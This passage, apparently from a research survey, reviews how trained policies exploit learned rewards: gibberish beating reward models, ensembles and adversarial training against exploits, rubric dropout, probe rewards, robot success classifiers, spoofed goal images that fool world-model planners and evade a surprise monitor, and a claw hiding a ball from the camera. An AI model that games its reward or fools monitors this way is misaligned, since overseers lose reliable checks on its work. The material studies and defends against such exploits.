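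A rough calculation suggests that whether the penalty outweighs the gain from gibberish depends on β. Suppose the starting policy gives each token of a 2,000-token gibberish answer a probability of one in a hundred. A policy that always writes this answer is then 2,000 × log 100, or about 9,200 nats, from the starting policy. With β = 0.01, the penalty is 92 points, far more than the 26 points gained over GPT-5's answer. With β = 0.001, the penalty is about 9 points, and the gibberish would still score higher after the penalty if the policy ever produced it during training.

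Huang and colleagues used the same Skywork reward model for ordinary training, and their policies improved. An 8-billion-weight Llama model's win rate rose from 22.6% to 30.2%. Limiting answers to 512 tokens may also have helped. When Zhang and colleagues cut short the gibberish from the version that used the other vocabulary, even the first 1,792 tokens scored below GPT-5's average. The score jumped from about 7 to over 30 only near the full 2,048 tokens. That gibberish would have scored low in the shorter runs, although a search designed for short answers might find something else that scores well.

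### Ensembles of reward models

If errors differ from one reward model to the next, several models together should be harder to fool than one. Coste and colleagues trained five on the same comparisons, starting from the same pretrained language model but with different random seeds. They compared three ways of combining the scores:

- The mean of the five scores.
- The worst case, which is the lowest of the five.
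- An uncertainty-weighted score, which is the mean minus λ times the variance.

Suppose the five reward models in an ensemble give a fake answer scores of 9, 1, 2, 1 and 2, and all give a good answer 2.5. Averaging picks the fake answer because its mean is 3. Using the worst-case score picks the good answer, since the fake's lowest score is 1. Uncertainty weighting with λ = 0.5 also picks the good answer, since the fake's score falls to −1.6.

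The experiment copied the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues, with 25% of the preference labels flipped in some runs to imitate human disagreement. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 candidates, the gold score never began to fall under the two cautious methods, but it did under the mean when labels were flipped. The ensembles' final results were about 30% better than those of single reward models with clean labels, and about 75% better with flipped ones.

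The decline was harder to prevent with reinforcement learning. The cautious methods reduced it, but they needed a KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent it. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably.

An ensemble removes some false activations, because a text that only one member overrates no longer gets a high combined score. If every member overrates the text, all three methods fail. The members in this experiment shared their data and their pretrained encoder, so they probably shared many errors too.

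*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) took the sharing further by putting three final layers on one encoder. This used less compute than training three whole reward models and gave similar gold scores. But such an ensemble can't correct a collision in the encoder, because every final layer receives the same features. The similar scores may mean that the full ensemble wasn't correcting many collisions either.

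In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), Bukharin, Qian and colleagues conclude from this line of work, including Eisenstein and colleagues' *Helping or Herding?* (2023), that ensembles slow the exploitation of reward models but do not prevent it. They also tested whether disagreement between two reward models indicates a bad answer. Disagreement had almost no correlation with the gold score among ordinary answers (−0.05), but a strong negative one among answers written to exploit one of the models (−0.70). A penalty on disagreement therefore adds mostly noise until the policy starts producing unusual answers.

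### Training reward models on their own failures

Bukharin and colleagues used disagreement to look for exploits instead. In their method, Adv-RM, an attacking language model learns by reinforcement learning to write answers that one reward model scores highly and another scores very low. When an answer's score from the target, R₁, is above the average for ordinary answers to the same prompt, the attacker's reward is

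R₁ − λR₂.

The second reward model, R₂, corresponds to the laboratory that tests the robot's diamonds. Using R₂ takes far fewer resources than collecting human judgements, but it is not always right.

The attack worked on three leading reward models of the time. Human judges agreed that the high-scoring answer was the worse one in 100% of sampled pairs for a model with 27 billion weights, 83% for one with 70 billion and 79% for one with 340 billion. The smallest model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, the middle one to long texts with nonsense in the middle, and the largest to answers without punctuation. An attack on one model usually did not work on the others, which suggests that ensembles of independently built models may be harder to fool.

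Some of the attacks also fooled other language models. For the 70-billion-weight target, a Llama model with 405 billion weights judged the attack successful in only 24% of cases, while people did so in 83%. A laboratory that relied on the Llama model's judgments would miss most of these attacks.

The researchers repaired a reward model by adding about 1,000 comparisons to its training data, each with an ordinary answer as the winner and an exploit as the loser. These comparisons are effective training examples because the reward model gets them badly wrong. For example, if the exploit scores 5 and the ordinary answer scores 3, the gradient on the scores is 88% of its maximum. After two rounds of attacking and retraining, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained against the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with conventional training, although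 their best results in the gold-model experiment were only slightly better.

This changes the reward model's response to the exploits, so the method removes the false activations that the attacker found, and presumably similar ones. It can't remove a false activation that both reward models share, because the attacker gets no reward for finding it. A failed attack also doesn't prove that no exploit is left, because the attacker writes in natural language. Zhang and colleagues searched outside natural language, and they propose, as future work, training reward models on the gibberish they found.

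Results got worse beyond about 1,000 added comparisons containing exploits, perhaps because the exploits resembled one another and the reward model overfitted to them. The whole procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for conventional training.

### Caution toward unfamiliar answers

An engineer who doesn't know what the exploits look like could still distrust any answer unlike the usual ones. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, apply this idea to best-of-n sampling. They take the features T(x, y) from a layer of the reward model and train a second, smaller network P to predict them on typical answers. When P meets an unusual answer, its prediction tends to be poor, so the size of the error indicates how unfamiliar the answer is. The program then picks the answer with the highest value of

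R(x, y) − λ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖².

They trained P only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, and then tested it on that set and two harder ones. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the program chose from 512 candidates:

| Method of choosing | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Reward model and caution | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
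| Caution alone | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

Without caution, accuracy on GSM8K had peaked at 79.3% with fewer candidates. In one example, the reward model ranked a long solution to a laundry problem first among 1,000 answers, although the solution's neatly numbered steps ended in the wrong result. With caution, the same solution ranked 996th.

The last column shows that on BigBench-Hard, which contains reasoning problems of many kinds, the program did better by ignoring the reward model entirely. At that point, the answers the reward model scored highest were so often wrong that adding its score to the caution penalty halved the accuracy. The penalty had steered the choice away from answers where the score was least reliable, but it had not repaired the reward model.

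It also barely penalizes familiar mistakes. If ordinary answers often contain apologies, P predicts their features well and the penalty is small. An unusual answer receives the full penalty even if it is excellent.

Versions of the second network that predicted the features more accurately generally produced worse choices, apparently because they also predicted the features of unusual answers. The features also have to come from the reward model. When P learned to predict the output of a random network instead, the best accuracy at 512 candidates was 74.9%, against 81.0% with the reward model's features in the same comparison. The tests cover only best-of-n, where the language model stays fixed. In reinforcement learning the typical answer changes, so a penalty based on the old answers might hold back real improvements as well as exploits.

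### Rubric dropout

In some training, a general language model judges responses against a rubric, a list of criteria for each prompt. The judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted fraction met. The rubric makes the standard explicit, but the judge can still mark a criterion as met when it isn't.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when a policy trains on such a reward for a long time. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with a weaker judge. Every 20 steps, both that judge and a stronger one graded the policy's answers to a separate set of questions. Both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score, used as the gold score, peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, the gold score fell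 21.5 points from its peak by step 600.

The stronger judge can make mistakes, but a constant bias would raise or lower its whole curve without making it turn down. The curves alone can't rule out that its errors changed as the policy changed, but the answers themselves support the simpler explanation that they got worse. Late in training, they consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit. The training judge's errors were also almost entirely in the policy's favor. It often credited criteria that the stronger judge rejected, while the reverse happened at most 3.1% of the time. Selection for high scores should produce this pattern, because a policy gains nothing from errors that lower its score.

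The proposed remedy is to leave out a random part of the rubric at each training step. All answers to a prompt are scored on the same reduced rubric, so comparisons between them remain fair. Suppose two answers each beat the average by 4 points. One gets all 4 from a single criterion, and the other gets 1 point from each of four. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both keep 2 points on average. But the first answer loses its whole advantage in half of the steps, while the second does so in only one step in 16 on average. The second answer's advantage varies less, so training reinforces that answer more steadily. Yang and colleagues offer this explanation as intuition, not as an established mechanism.

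With half the criteria dropped, the average gold score over steps 400 to 600 was 30.1% on medical questions, compared with 28.2% without dropout, and 57.4% on science questions, compared with 50.4%. The peaks were about the same, so dropout mainly slowed the decline. Even with dropout, the gold score on science fell 16.4 points. Dropping 60% of the criteria made medical results slightly worse than no dropout, perhaps because too little of the rubric was left to describe a good answer. For the smallest model, with 1.7 billion weights, dropping half made no difference on medical questions.

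Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria reward the same heading, independent dropout at 50% removes both only a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore tried dropping similar criteria together, which removes both half the time. The gold scores improved further.

Rubric dropout leaves every false activation in place. An empty template that wrongly passes a criterion still passes whenever the judge uses that criterion. But training reinforces the template less reliably, which may make the method worthwhile, since it needs no additional calls to the judge.

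### Updating the reward model as the policy changes

Collecting new human judgements as the policy changes is expensive, so Huang and colleagues' method, R2M, updates the reward model during training without them. It also gives the reward model's final layer the policy's hidden states as the policy processes the answer. After each step, R2M retrains the final layer and the small component that reads these states, while the reward model's encoder stays frozen.

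There is some evidence that the hidden states contain useful information. The researchers sorted a policy's answers by hand into those that exploited the reward model and those that didn't. The average similarity of hidden states was 0.67 among exploiting answers and 0.75 among normal ones, but only 0.45 between the two groups.

For the 8-billion-weight Llama model, R2M raised the win rate from 30.2% to 38.2%, and the answers were 8% shorter than with ordinary training. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public collection of preference data, rose from 72.3% to 78.6%. When the researchers replaced the policy's states with random noise, the win rate was 26.4%, so the improvement didn't come from retraining alone.

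R2M's weakness is that its labels come from the reward model itself. For each prompt, it treats the answers that the reward model scores highest and lowest as winner and loser. If the reward model mistakenly gives an apology the top score, the preference loss pushes that score up further. A second term in the loss spreads out the scores within each group of answers, which may make a mistaken ranking more confident.

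On the other hand, the policy's states come from a second encoder, so they may still distinguish a good answer from a bad one when the reward model's encoder represents both the same way. R2M could therefore remove some false activations and entrench others. The rise in accuracy suggests that it corrects more errors than it adds on ordinary comparisons. But these comparisons are a poor test for rare exploits, and the Skywork model had also done well on them, yet the gibberish fooled it.

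### Internal features as rewards

Most reward models use a language model's features without identifying any of them. A more direct approach is to find a feature for the property engineers want and reward the policy for activating it. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) lists several earlier methods that read reward signals from a model's internal states. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) built a full training process around this approach to reduce hallucinations, the false claims that language models make up.

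The researchers started from Gemma-3-12B-IT and trained probes on its internal activations. One probe finds factual claims in the model's text, and another estimates whether each claim is false. When the second probe flags a claim, the model has to keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections, and these scores are the reward. Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the probes' training data using web searches.

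The policy might learn to produce activations that satisfy the probe without writing anything more accurate. To prevent this, the reward probes read a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the policy's text, so the policy can raise its reward only by changing what it writes. The text itself could still cause false activations in the frozen copy, so the reward also includes factors for legibility and staying on topic. Gibberish like that of Zhang and colleagues should score badly on both, but the original Gemma model judges these factors and may itself be exploitable.

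With the probes picking the best of 32 attempts at each repair, the complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Of that reduction, 10 percentage points came from the policy making fewer false claims in the first place, and 13 came from repairs to individual claims. The remaining 35 came from inserting the repairs into the answer while the model was still writing it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. When the same probes monitored the original model without any training, they reduced hallucinations by roughly 31%.

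Without inserted repairs, the policy made 63.4 factual claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it didn't get this result by avoiding them. The reward probes also ranked repairs about equally well whether they read the frozen model or the trained one, so training had apparently not corrupted the features they relied on. Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for using Gemini with web search.

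This is good evidence that a policy can optimize a feature for a while and gain the property that feature tracks. Prasad and colleagues conclude that, in their experiment, learning to be accurate was easier than evading the probe. They trained for 360 steps and say that further optimization could change this. The final evaluation used much the same Gemini procedure that labelled the probes' training data, so it could miss errors that Gemini and the probes share, although the researchers checked many of the labels by hand.

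Using internal features is less risky when they don't determine the reward. In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026), a probe on the policy's hidden states predicts the average reward for a prompt, while a separate program checks the answers and assigns the reward. Training subtracts the prediction from the reward to reduce noise. Suppose the true average is 0.5 and the probe predicts 0.7. A correct answer then counts as 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 and a wrong one as 0 − 0.7 = −0.7. The correct answer still scores one point higher, so the probe's error can make learning noisier, but it doesn't favor wrong answers.

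## Goals given to robots and planners as images

Photographing a finished task, such as a book on a shelf or a diamond on a tray, is usually easier than writing a program to recognize it, which takes extra sensors or a purpose-built vision system. Engineers either train a classifier on many pictures of success and reward the robot when it classifies the camera's view as success, or give a planner one picture and have it search for actions that lead to a view with matching features. In both cases, the robot acts to increase a score V that a network computes from images.

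A language model directly writes the text that a reward model scores, whereas a robot has to move itself or other objects to get a high-scoring image from its camera. This prevents the robot from producing many of the images that would falsely activate the goal feature, but others remain very easy to produce.

### Success classifiers

A success classifier takes a camera image of a state s and outputs p(s), its estimate of the probability that the task is complete. The usual reward is

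r(s) = log p(s).

The logarithm lets the robot learn before it has ever succeeded. If a movement raises p from 0.0001 to 0.01, the classifier still rates failure as almost certain, but the reward rises by 4.6. A classifier can also express goals that no single picture can, as Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) point out in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*. They trained a robot to put a book into any empty slot on a shelf, and it usually chose the nearest one.

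Engineers can photograph the finished task but not every way of failing to finish it, so the training set's examples of failure are incomplete. As the robot learns, it reaches states unlike any in the training set, and some of them get a high p by accident. Singh and colleagues say that only a set of failures covering the whole range of possible states would rule this out in advance.

In *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier to separate examples of success from states that a randomly acting robot had visited. They then kept the classifier fixed and used its output to train simulated robots. One four-legged robot had to crawl to a spot 3 metres away. When its objective was to be at the goal at every step, it finished 2.71 metres from the goal on average. When it only had to get there once, it finished 3.93 metres away, farther than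 it started. A robot arm also failed to push a cylinder to a target.

The researchers attribute such failures to policies that exploit the classifier. The distances alone can't confirm this, because a classifier that gave every state nearly the same low score would also leave a robot far from its goal. Their fix is better evidence for this explanation because it directly targets false activations.

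### Treating visited states as failures

The repair is called VICE, after the initials of the paper's title. It keeps training the classifier while the robot learns, by repeating three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the states it visits.
2. Train the classifier to separate the examples of success from the visited states, all of which count as failures.
3. Update the policy to raise the classifier's score.

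If the robot finds a glass bead that the classifier accepts, the bead soon appears among the examples of failure and its score falls. Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024), whose software package *SERL* includes VICE, compare the process to a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces fakes and another learns to detect them.

A classifier can still score real successes above failures when every visited state is counted as a failure, even though some of those states are real successes. Suppose it trains on 100 example photographs of diamonds, labeled as successes, and 100 visited states, of which 60 show glass and 40 show diamonds. If it can tell the two apart, its best estimate of the probability of success is 0 for glass, because no glass appears among the successes. For diamonds it is 100/140, or 0.71, because 100 of the 140 diamond images are labeled as successes. Even if the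 robot brought a diamond every time, the estimate for diamonds would fall only to 0.5.

VICE also corrects for how often the policy does something. Its classifier has the form

D = p / (p + π),

where p is the learned score of a state and action, and π is the probability that the policy chooses that action. When the policy becomes more likely to take a successful action, π rises and D can fall without any change in p. Real successes can therefore keep their score as the robot improves.

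With VICE, the four-legged robot finished 0.64 metres from its goal instead of 2.71, and the arm's final distance fell from 0.25 to 0.09. A true reward of 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere did worse, with final distances of 1.61 for the four-legged robot and 0.17 for the arm. The true reward is never wrong, but it gives the robot no guidance until it reaches the goal by chance. An engineer who replaces a learned score with a perfect test may therefore lose more from slower learning than they gain by avoiding false activations.

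VICE needs many examples of success, 500 for the four-legged robot and 10,000 for the arm. With too few examples, the classifier can memorize them and reject real successes that look slightly different from them. Singh and colleagues add that the original version of VICE needs millions of steps of experience, which is impractical on a physical robot.

Nor can VICE separate glass from diamonds that look the same to the camera. The classifier in the example would give both 100/200.

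### Asking a person about the highest scorers

Singh and colleagues used fewer examples by also asking a person questions. At regular intervals, their program picks the state with the highest p since the last question and shows its image to the person, who says whether the task is complete. The answer becomes a new training label.

A common rule in machine learning is to request labels for the cases where a classifier is least certain. The researchers found that this worked poorly, because the classifier only has to stop accepting failures, not be accurate everywhere, and the failures it accepts can only be among the states with high scores.

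They tested the questions and a faster version of VICE, separately and together, on a physical arm. It had to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box, and put a book on a shelf. The table gives the success rate over 10 trials of each trained policy:

| Task | Fixed classifier | Questions only | VICE only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Cloth | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
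| Book | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

The difference between the first and last columns is too large to be chance variation among the trials, even with only ten of them. Neither repair was reliable alone. The questions label only one state in every 250 or 500, so most false activations go uncorrected. VICE uses every state, but here it had only 80 examples of success. In the combined method, each "yes" adds a new example of success, and VICE already treats the other states as failures.

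The combined method required 80 photographs, 25 to 75 answers and 90 minutes to 4 hours of robot time per task. A laboratory could do this routinely, although someone has to be available throughout.

The person judges the same kind of image as the classifier, 84 × 84 pixels in these experiments. If a glass bead looks like a diamond at that size, the person will answer "yes", and the program will add glass to the examples of success. Asking the person then reinforces the error it was meant to correct. Someone who inspected the object instead of the picture could avoid this.

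A simple reward that the robot can measure exactly, without a learned score, can still track the wrong property. For the cloth task, Singh and colleagues also tried a reward based only on how close the gripper was to its final position. The robot moved its gripper straight there and left the cloth undraped.

### Fixed classifiers in current practice

Some recent robotics systems use fixed classifiers again, trained on better examples of failure. SERL offers VICE as an option, but in its experiments two tasks used ordinary classifiers and the third used a ground-truth reward. Its policies succeeded in all 100 trials of each task.

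Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, train a classifier to recognize success from images. They typically collect about 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes, and add more if the classifier makes mistakes. Its accuracy is generally above 95%. Their robots assembled computer and furniture parts with a 100% success rate, usually after one to two and a half hours of training. A person could take control during most of this training to correct the robot.

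NVIDIA's Johannsmeier and Narang describe a similar method in *PAKT* (2026). For each of four insertion tasks, they collected about 1,500 images of success and 3,000 of failure. They deliberately included failures that look like success, such as a memory module that is only partly inserted, sits crookedly or touches the wrong slot. They trained a classifier on each task's images and froze it before the robot began to learn. The reward is 1 if the classifier's output exceeds 0.85 and 0 otherwise. Final success rates were between 98% and 100%.

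An accuracy of 95% would not be enough on its own. If a classifier wrongly accepted 1% of failed images and its errors were independent, a failed attempt lasting 150 images, as in three of NVIDIA's tasks, would include at least one false success 78% of the time. Real errors cluster because consecutive images look alike, so the figure would be lower for a policy that behaved randomly. But a policy in training will return to any place where it finds a reward.

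Several features of these systems probably keep this from happening. The robot starts within a few centimetres of its target, holding the part, so it meets only a small range of scenes. Human demonstrations lead it toward real success early on, and an operator can intervene when it goes wrong. The difficult examples cover the mistakes it is most likely to make near the target. The threshold may also help, since it removes any benefit from raising an output of 0.9 to 0.99, although it gives full reward to a false success that scores 0.86. None of these papers measures how much each feature contributes, and their success is weak evidence that the same classifier would work for a robot that roams a building.

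### An image generator that wrote the number

The same kind of reward can train a system that produces images. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applied it to a diffusion model, which makes a picture by starting with random noise and removing it in many small steps. A second network, LLaVA, described each picture in words, and the reward measured how closely the description matched the original prompt.

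Training made the model's pictures much more faithful to prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike", which the original model never managed to depict. Nearly all of the pictures also became more like cartoons, although nobody had asked for that. The researchers suggest this happened because animals doing human activities usually appear in cartoons, or because simple drawings are easier for LLaVA to recognize.

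Training went worse when the reward depended on drawing a particular number of animals, and the generator learned to write something resembling the number into the picture. One image has the letters "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. The paper reports no known general-purpose way to prevent such exploits. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024) is one of the later attempts to reduce them.

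The trick resembles the handwritten note that made CLIP classify an apple as an iPod. A person who understood the weakness wrote that note, whereas the image generator learned its trick in training from the scores alone. The generator had an advantage over any robot because it controls every pixel of LLaVA's input image.

### Planning toward the features of a goal image

A planner can work from a single picture if it has an encoder φ and a world model, a network that predicts which features will follow from an action. It proceeds as follows:

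1. Encode the current camera image and the goal image. The features of the goal image, z_g, are the goal embedding.
2. For a candidate sequence of actions, apply the world model once per action to predict the final features, ẑ.
3. Score the sequence by its squared distance from the goal, ‖ẑ − z_g‖². Lower is better.
4. Search for the sequence with the lowest distance, carry out its first few actions, take a new picture and plan again.

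Planners commonly do the search in two ways. The cross-entropy method draws many random sequences, keeps the best, draws new sequences similar to those, and repeats. Gradient-based planning differentiates the distance with respect to the actions and adjusts them step by step, much as an attacker adjusts the pixels of an image.

Suppose the robot's camera features are shine and transparency, and the goal picture shows a diamond at (3, 2). In one plan, the robot reaches for a diamond behind some clutter. The world model predicts (3, 2), a squared distance of 0 from the goal, but the gripper would actually knock the diamond away and leave an empty tray at (0, 0), a squared distance of 13. In another plan, the robot picks up a glass bead that also has features (3, 2). The world model again predicts a distance of 0, and this prediction is correct, but the robot still doesn't get a diamond.

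### The model-simulator gap

Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) studied the first kind of failure in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*. They ran each plan in a simulator, encoded the final image, and compared its actual distance from the goal with the predicted one:

gap = ‖φ(o_final) − z_g‖² − ‖ẑ − z_g‖².

A large positive gap means the plan works much better in the world model than in the simulator. For the knocked-away diamond, the gap is 13 − 0 = 13.

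As gradient-based planning proceeded on 50 new problems in a maze, the predicted distance fell but the actual distance did not, so the gap between them grew. The cross-entropy method produced almost no gap with the same world model.

Agrawal and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, following the gradient can lead to feature values outside the world model's training data, where its predictions are poor. Second, training a network to predict the next state doesn't give it well-behaved gradients, so the planner can settle on a sequence that looks good only because of a local error. The difference also fits the earlier arithmetic of aligned and random changes, with the world model's small errors in place of pixel changes.

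They tried two repairs, both of which left the encoder frozen. The first, online training, runs the planner's own action sequences in the simulator and trains the world model on the results. The second, adversarial training, makes small changes to recorded features and actions instead of pixels, and trains the world model to predict the recorded outcome despite them.

The table gives success rates on three simulated tasks. Push-T requires pushing a T-shaped block into position, and the other two involve finding a way past walls.

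| Task | Gradient planning | After online training | After adversarial training | Cross-entropy method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |

Online training did not reduce the gap, and it improved results on only one task. This is somewhat surprising because online training, like VICE, collects the cases where the optimizer went wrong. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that missing data wasn't the main cause of the gap. Adversarial training did reduce it, and also made the distance change more smoothly as the actions changed, with fewer false minima for the planner to settle in.

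The cross-entropy method avoids the problem, but it is slow. On Push-T, it took between a few minutes and over half an hour to plan one stretch of actions, while gradient-based planning took between seconds and a couple of minutes. Random search also gets harder as the number of joints grows, so engineers will have reasons to prefer gradients.

Closing the gap does not fix the glass bead failure. Both terms in the formula use φ, so the gap compares predicted features with actual features, not with the state of the world. The bead's gap is 0 before and after either repair. A better world model could make this failure more common, because the planner would reach the bead more reliably.

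The success rates show that encoder errors were not a serious obstacle in these experiments. Success on PointMaze reached 98%, so matching the features there nearly always meant completing the task. But the goals were ordinary images from recorded runs, and nothing selected for images that the encoder misreads.

### When the encoder misreads the goal

*Spoofing the Latent State* (Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when someone does select for such inputs. It studies LeWorldModel, whose encoder turns a 224 × 224 pixel image into 192 numbers and whose world model predicts those numbers. LeWorldModel plans with the cross-entropy method, the search method that produced almost no gap in the maze.

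For Push-T, the researchers first rendered a picture of a wrong goal, with the block about 17 pixels from its proper place. They then altered the correct goal image until its features matched those of the wrong one, changing no pixel value by more than 4 out of 255. This took about half a second per image and used the same kind of feature matching that Sabour and colleagues used on photographs. The planner received the altered goal image and unaltered camera images.

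A change to the goal image that people can't see reduced the success rate from 87.0% to 32.3%. Random noise of up to 8/255, twice the size of that change, had no measurable effect. The noise moved the features by at most 0.42, while faking a block position required moving them by 7 to 18.

The same attack worked to different degrees on three other tasks. In Two-Room, an agent goes to a target position; in Reacher, a jointed arm moves into a pose; in Cube, a robot moves a cube. The "wrong goal" column gives the success rate when the planner received an unaltered picture of the wrong goal, which is roughly the lowest rate this kind of deception could cause.

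| Task | Original goal image | Altered by 4/255 | Altered by 8/255 | Wrong goal | Noise of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 87.0% | 32.3% | 21.3% | 18.3% | 87.7% |
| Two-Room | 86.0% | 38.4% | 30.0% | 38.4% | 87.2% |
| Reacher | 61.2% | 29.6% | 26.0% | 17.6% | 60.4% |
| Cube | 70.0% | 53.6% | 53.2% | 55.6% | 70.8% |

With changes of 8/255 on Push-T, the block finished closer to the fake position than to the real one in 65% of runs. In those runs, the planner planned effectively toward the wrong goal because the encoder had encoded the goal incorrectly. The changes did less harm on Cube because the cube was already close enough to its goal at the start of 73% of runs, so a wrong goal often made little difference.

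LeWorldModel has a monitor called surprise, which measures how far the features of each new camera image are from the predicted ones. It can't detect this attack, because the world model never predicts the goal image. Altering the camera images instead of the goal reduced success on Push-T to 35.3% at 4/255. Surprise always detected a single altered frame, since the block seemed to jump. When every frame was altered consistently, it detected only about half of the cases at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Like the model-simulator gap, surprise compares features with features, so an error that affects both sides equally goes undetected.

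In all of these attacks, the change was made by an outsider who had the encoder's weights, could render the scene with the block moved, and could edit the digital image before the encoder received it. A robot's ordinary block-pushing actions give it none of these abilities. The experiment therefore shows that severe encoder errors exist and that search can find them, but not that a planner would encounter them.

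The paper also reports a failure that involved no attacker. When the researchers re-rendered Reacher's goal image with the arm in exactly the same pose, their software drew the checkered floor slightly shifted. Replacing the original goal image with this one cut the success rate from 56.0% to 27.3%. In feature space, shifting the floor put the image farther from the original goal (a squared distance of 223) than moving the arm by 23 degrees did (193).

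The encoder had not been given the information that floors don't matter, and a goal image doesn't contain it. Engineers can provide this information to a classifier by including examples of success on many different floors in its training set. The researchers suggest, but did not test, several defences against deliberate attacks, including smoothing the images, adversarial training of the encoder, and checking that the goal image is consistent with the first camera frame.

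### What a robot's own actions can reach

An attacker who edits images can set each pixel independently. NVIDIA's classifiers receive 128 × 128 pixel images, each made of 49,152 numbers. The robot chooses 6 numbers per action and takes at most 150 actions in most tasks, so it controls no more than 900 numbers. The last image depends on even fewer, mainly the final positions of the gripper and the part it holds. The robot can therefore produce almost none of the patterns that a gradient search over pixels might find. It can still produce near misses, such as half-inserted parts, parts in the wrong slot and parts at unusual angles, which is why examples of these are so useful as a defence.

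Some adversarial patterns do survive in physical objects. An altered photograph usually stops fooling a classifier when the camera moves or the light changes. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, got around this by including such changes in the search. They looked for a surface pattern x′ that maximizes

E[ log P(target | t(x′)) − λ × distance(t(x′), t(x)) ],

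where t renders the object from a random viewpoint with random lighting and camera noise, and x is the original surface. The second term keeps the object looking normal.

Researchers printed a toy turtle with a pattern designed to make an image classifier label it a rifle. In 100 photographs from many angles, the classifier labeled the turtle a rifle 82 times and identified it correctly only twice. It labeled a printed baseball as espresso 59 times. It classified ordinary prints of the same objects correctly every time.

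A solid object can therefore cause a false activation. The researchers needed the classifier's weights, a model of the camera and a colour 3D printer to make theirs. A robot arm has no comparable way to paint a precise pattern on a stone, but it could pick up such an object if it found one. A dealer who knew the diamond robot's weights could offer it pebbles made to score highly, and the robot would only have to choose the one with the highest score.

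A robot can also search for errors by changing its viewpoint. Athalye and colleagues' simulated tests give a rough idea of how often this would work. They rendered ten unaltered objects from random viewpoints. The classifier was right only 69% of the time on average, but it gave the particular wrong answer they were looking for in about 0.01% of views. At ten images per second, a robot would see 10,000 views in about 17 minutes, so even an error this rare might turn up during training. The wrong answers in these tests were random categories such as "rifle", and a classifier would confuse glass with diamond far more often, but a robot's views of one workspace also vary much less than these renderings.

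Viewpoint matters particularly when the camera is on the robot's wrist, as in NVIDIA's system, because the arm's movements then determine which images the classifier receives. The printed turtle had to be misclassified from nearly every angle, and Athalye and colleagues found that a wider range of conditions generally required a larger alteration. A robot that controls its own camera needs only one angle from which the classifier mistakes a half-inserted module for a finished one.

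A policy can also block the camera's view. In an example from Ngo and colleagues, people rewarded a simulated claw for seeming to grasp a ball, and the policy learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball. This took less skill than grasping the ball, and the policy had full control over where the claw went. The example shows that training can find this solution without access to the judge's weights. The diamond robot could similarly hold its one diamond close to the lens to hide the pebbles on the tray.

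A second, fixed camera would expose most tricks that depend on one line of sight, because the robot would have to produce the right image in both cameras at once. It would not expose the glass bead, which looks like a diamond from every side. To detect the bead, the engineers need to measure hardness, for example with the scratch probe, and make sure that the robot presses the probe against the stone on the tray and not against a diamond it keeps for the test.

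## Goal features inside trained networks

Engineers built most of the scores described so far, then trained or steered something to raise them. Training can also leave a goal feature inside the agent, and this feature can mislead the agent even if every reward was correct. Nobody specified the feature, so researchers have to find it among the network's activations and show that it affects what the agent does before they can ask what else activates it.

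### A maze runner that follows its cheese feature

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for a goal feature in one of the maze-running agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. In training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes runs to it and sometimes to the top right, which is a case of goal misgeneralization.

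The researchers first checked whether the agent's choice was random. They collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner separate at some square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A simple statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4% of the time. One was the straight-line distance from the separating square to the cheese, which mattered even after accounting for the number of steps. The agent seems to be attracted to cheese that looks close, even though an efficient maze runner would ignore straight-line distance because it can't walk through walls.

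About halfway through, the network has 32,768 activations, arranged in 128 channels. Each channel is a 16 × 16 grid that works roughly as a map of the maze. By looking at these maps, the researchers found 11 channels with high values wherever the cheese was.

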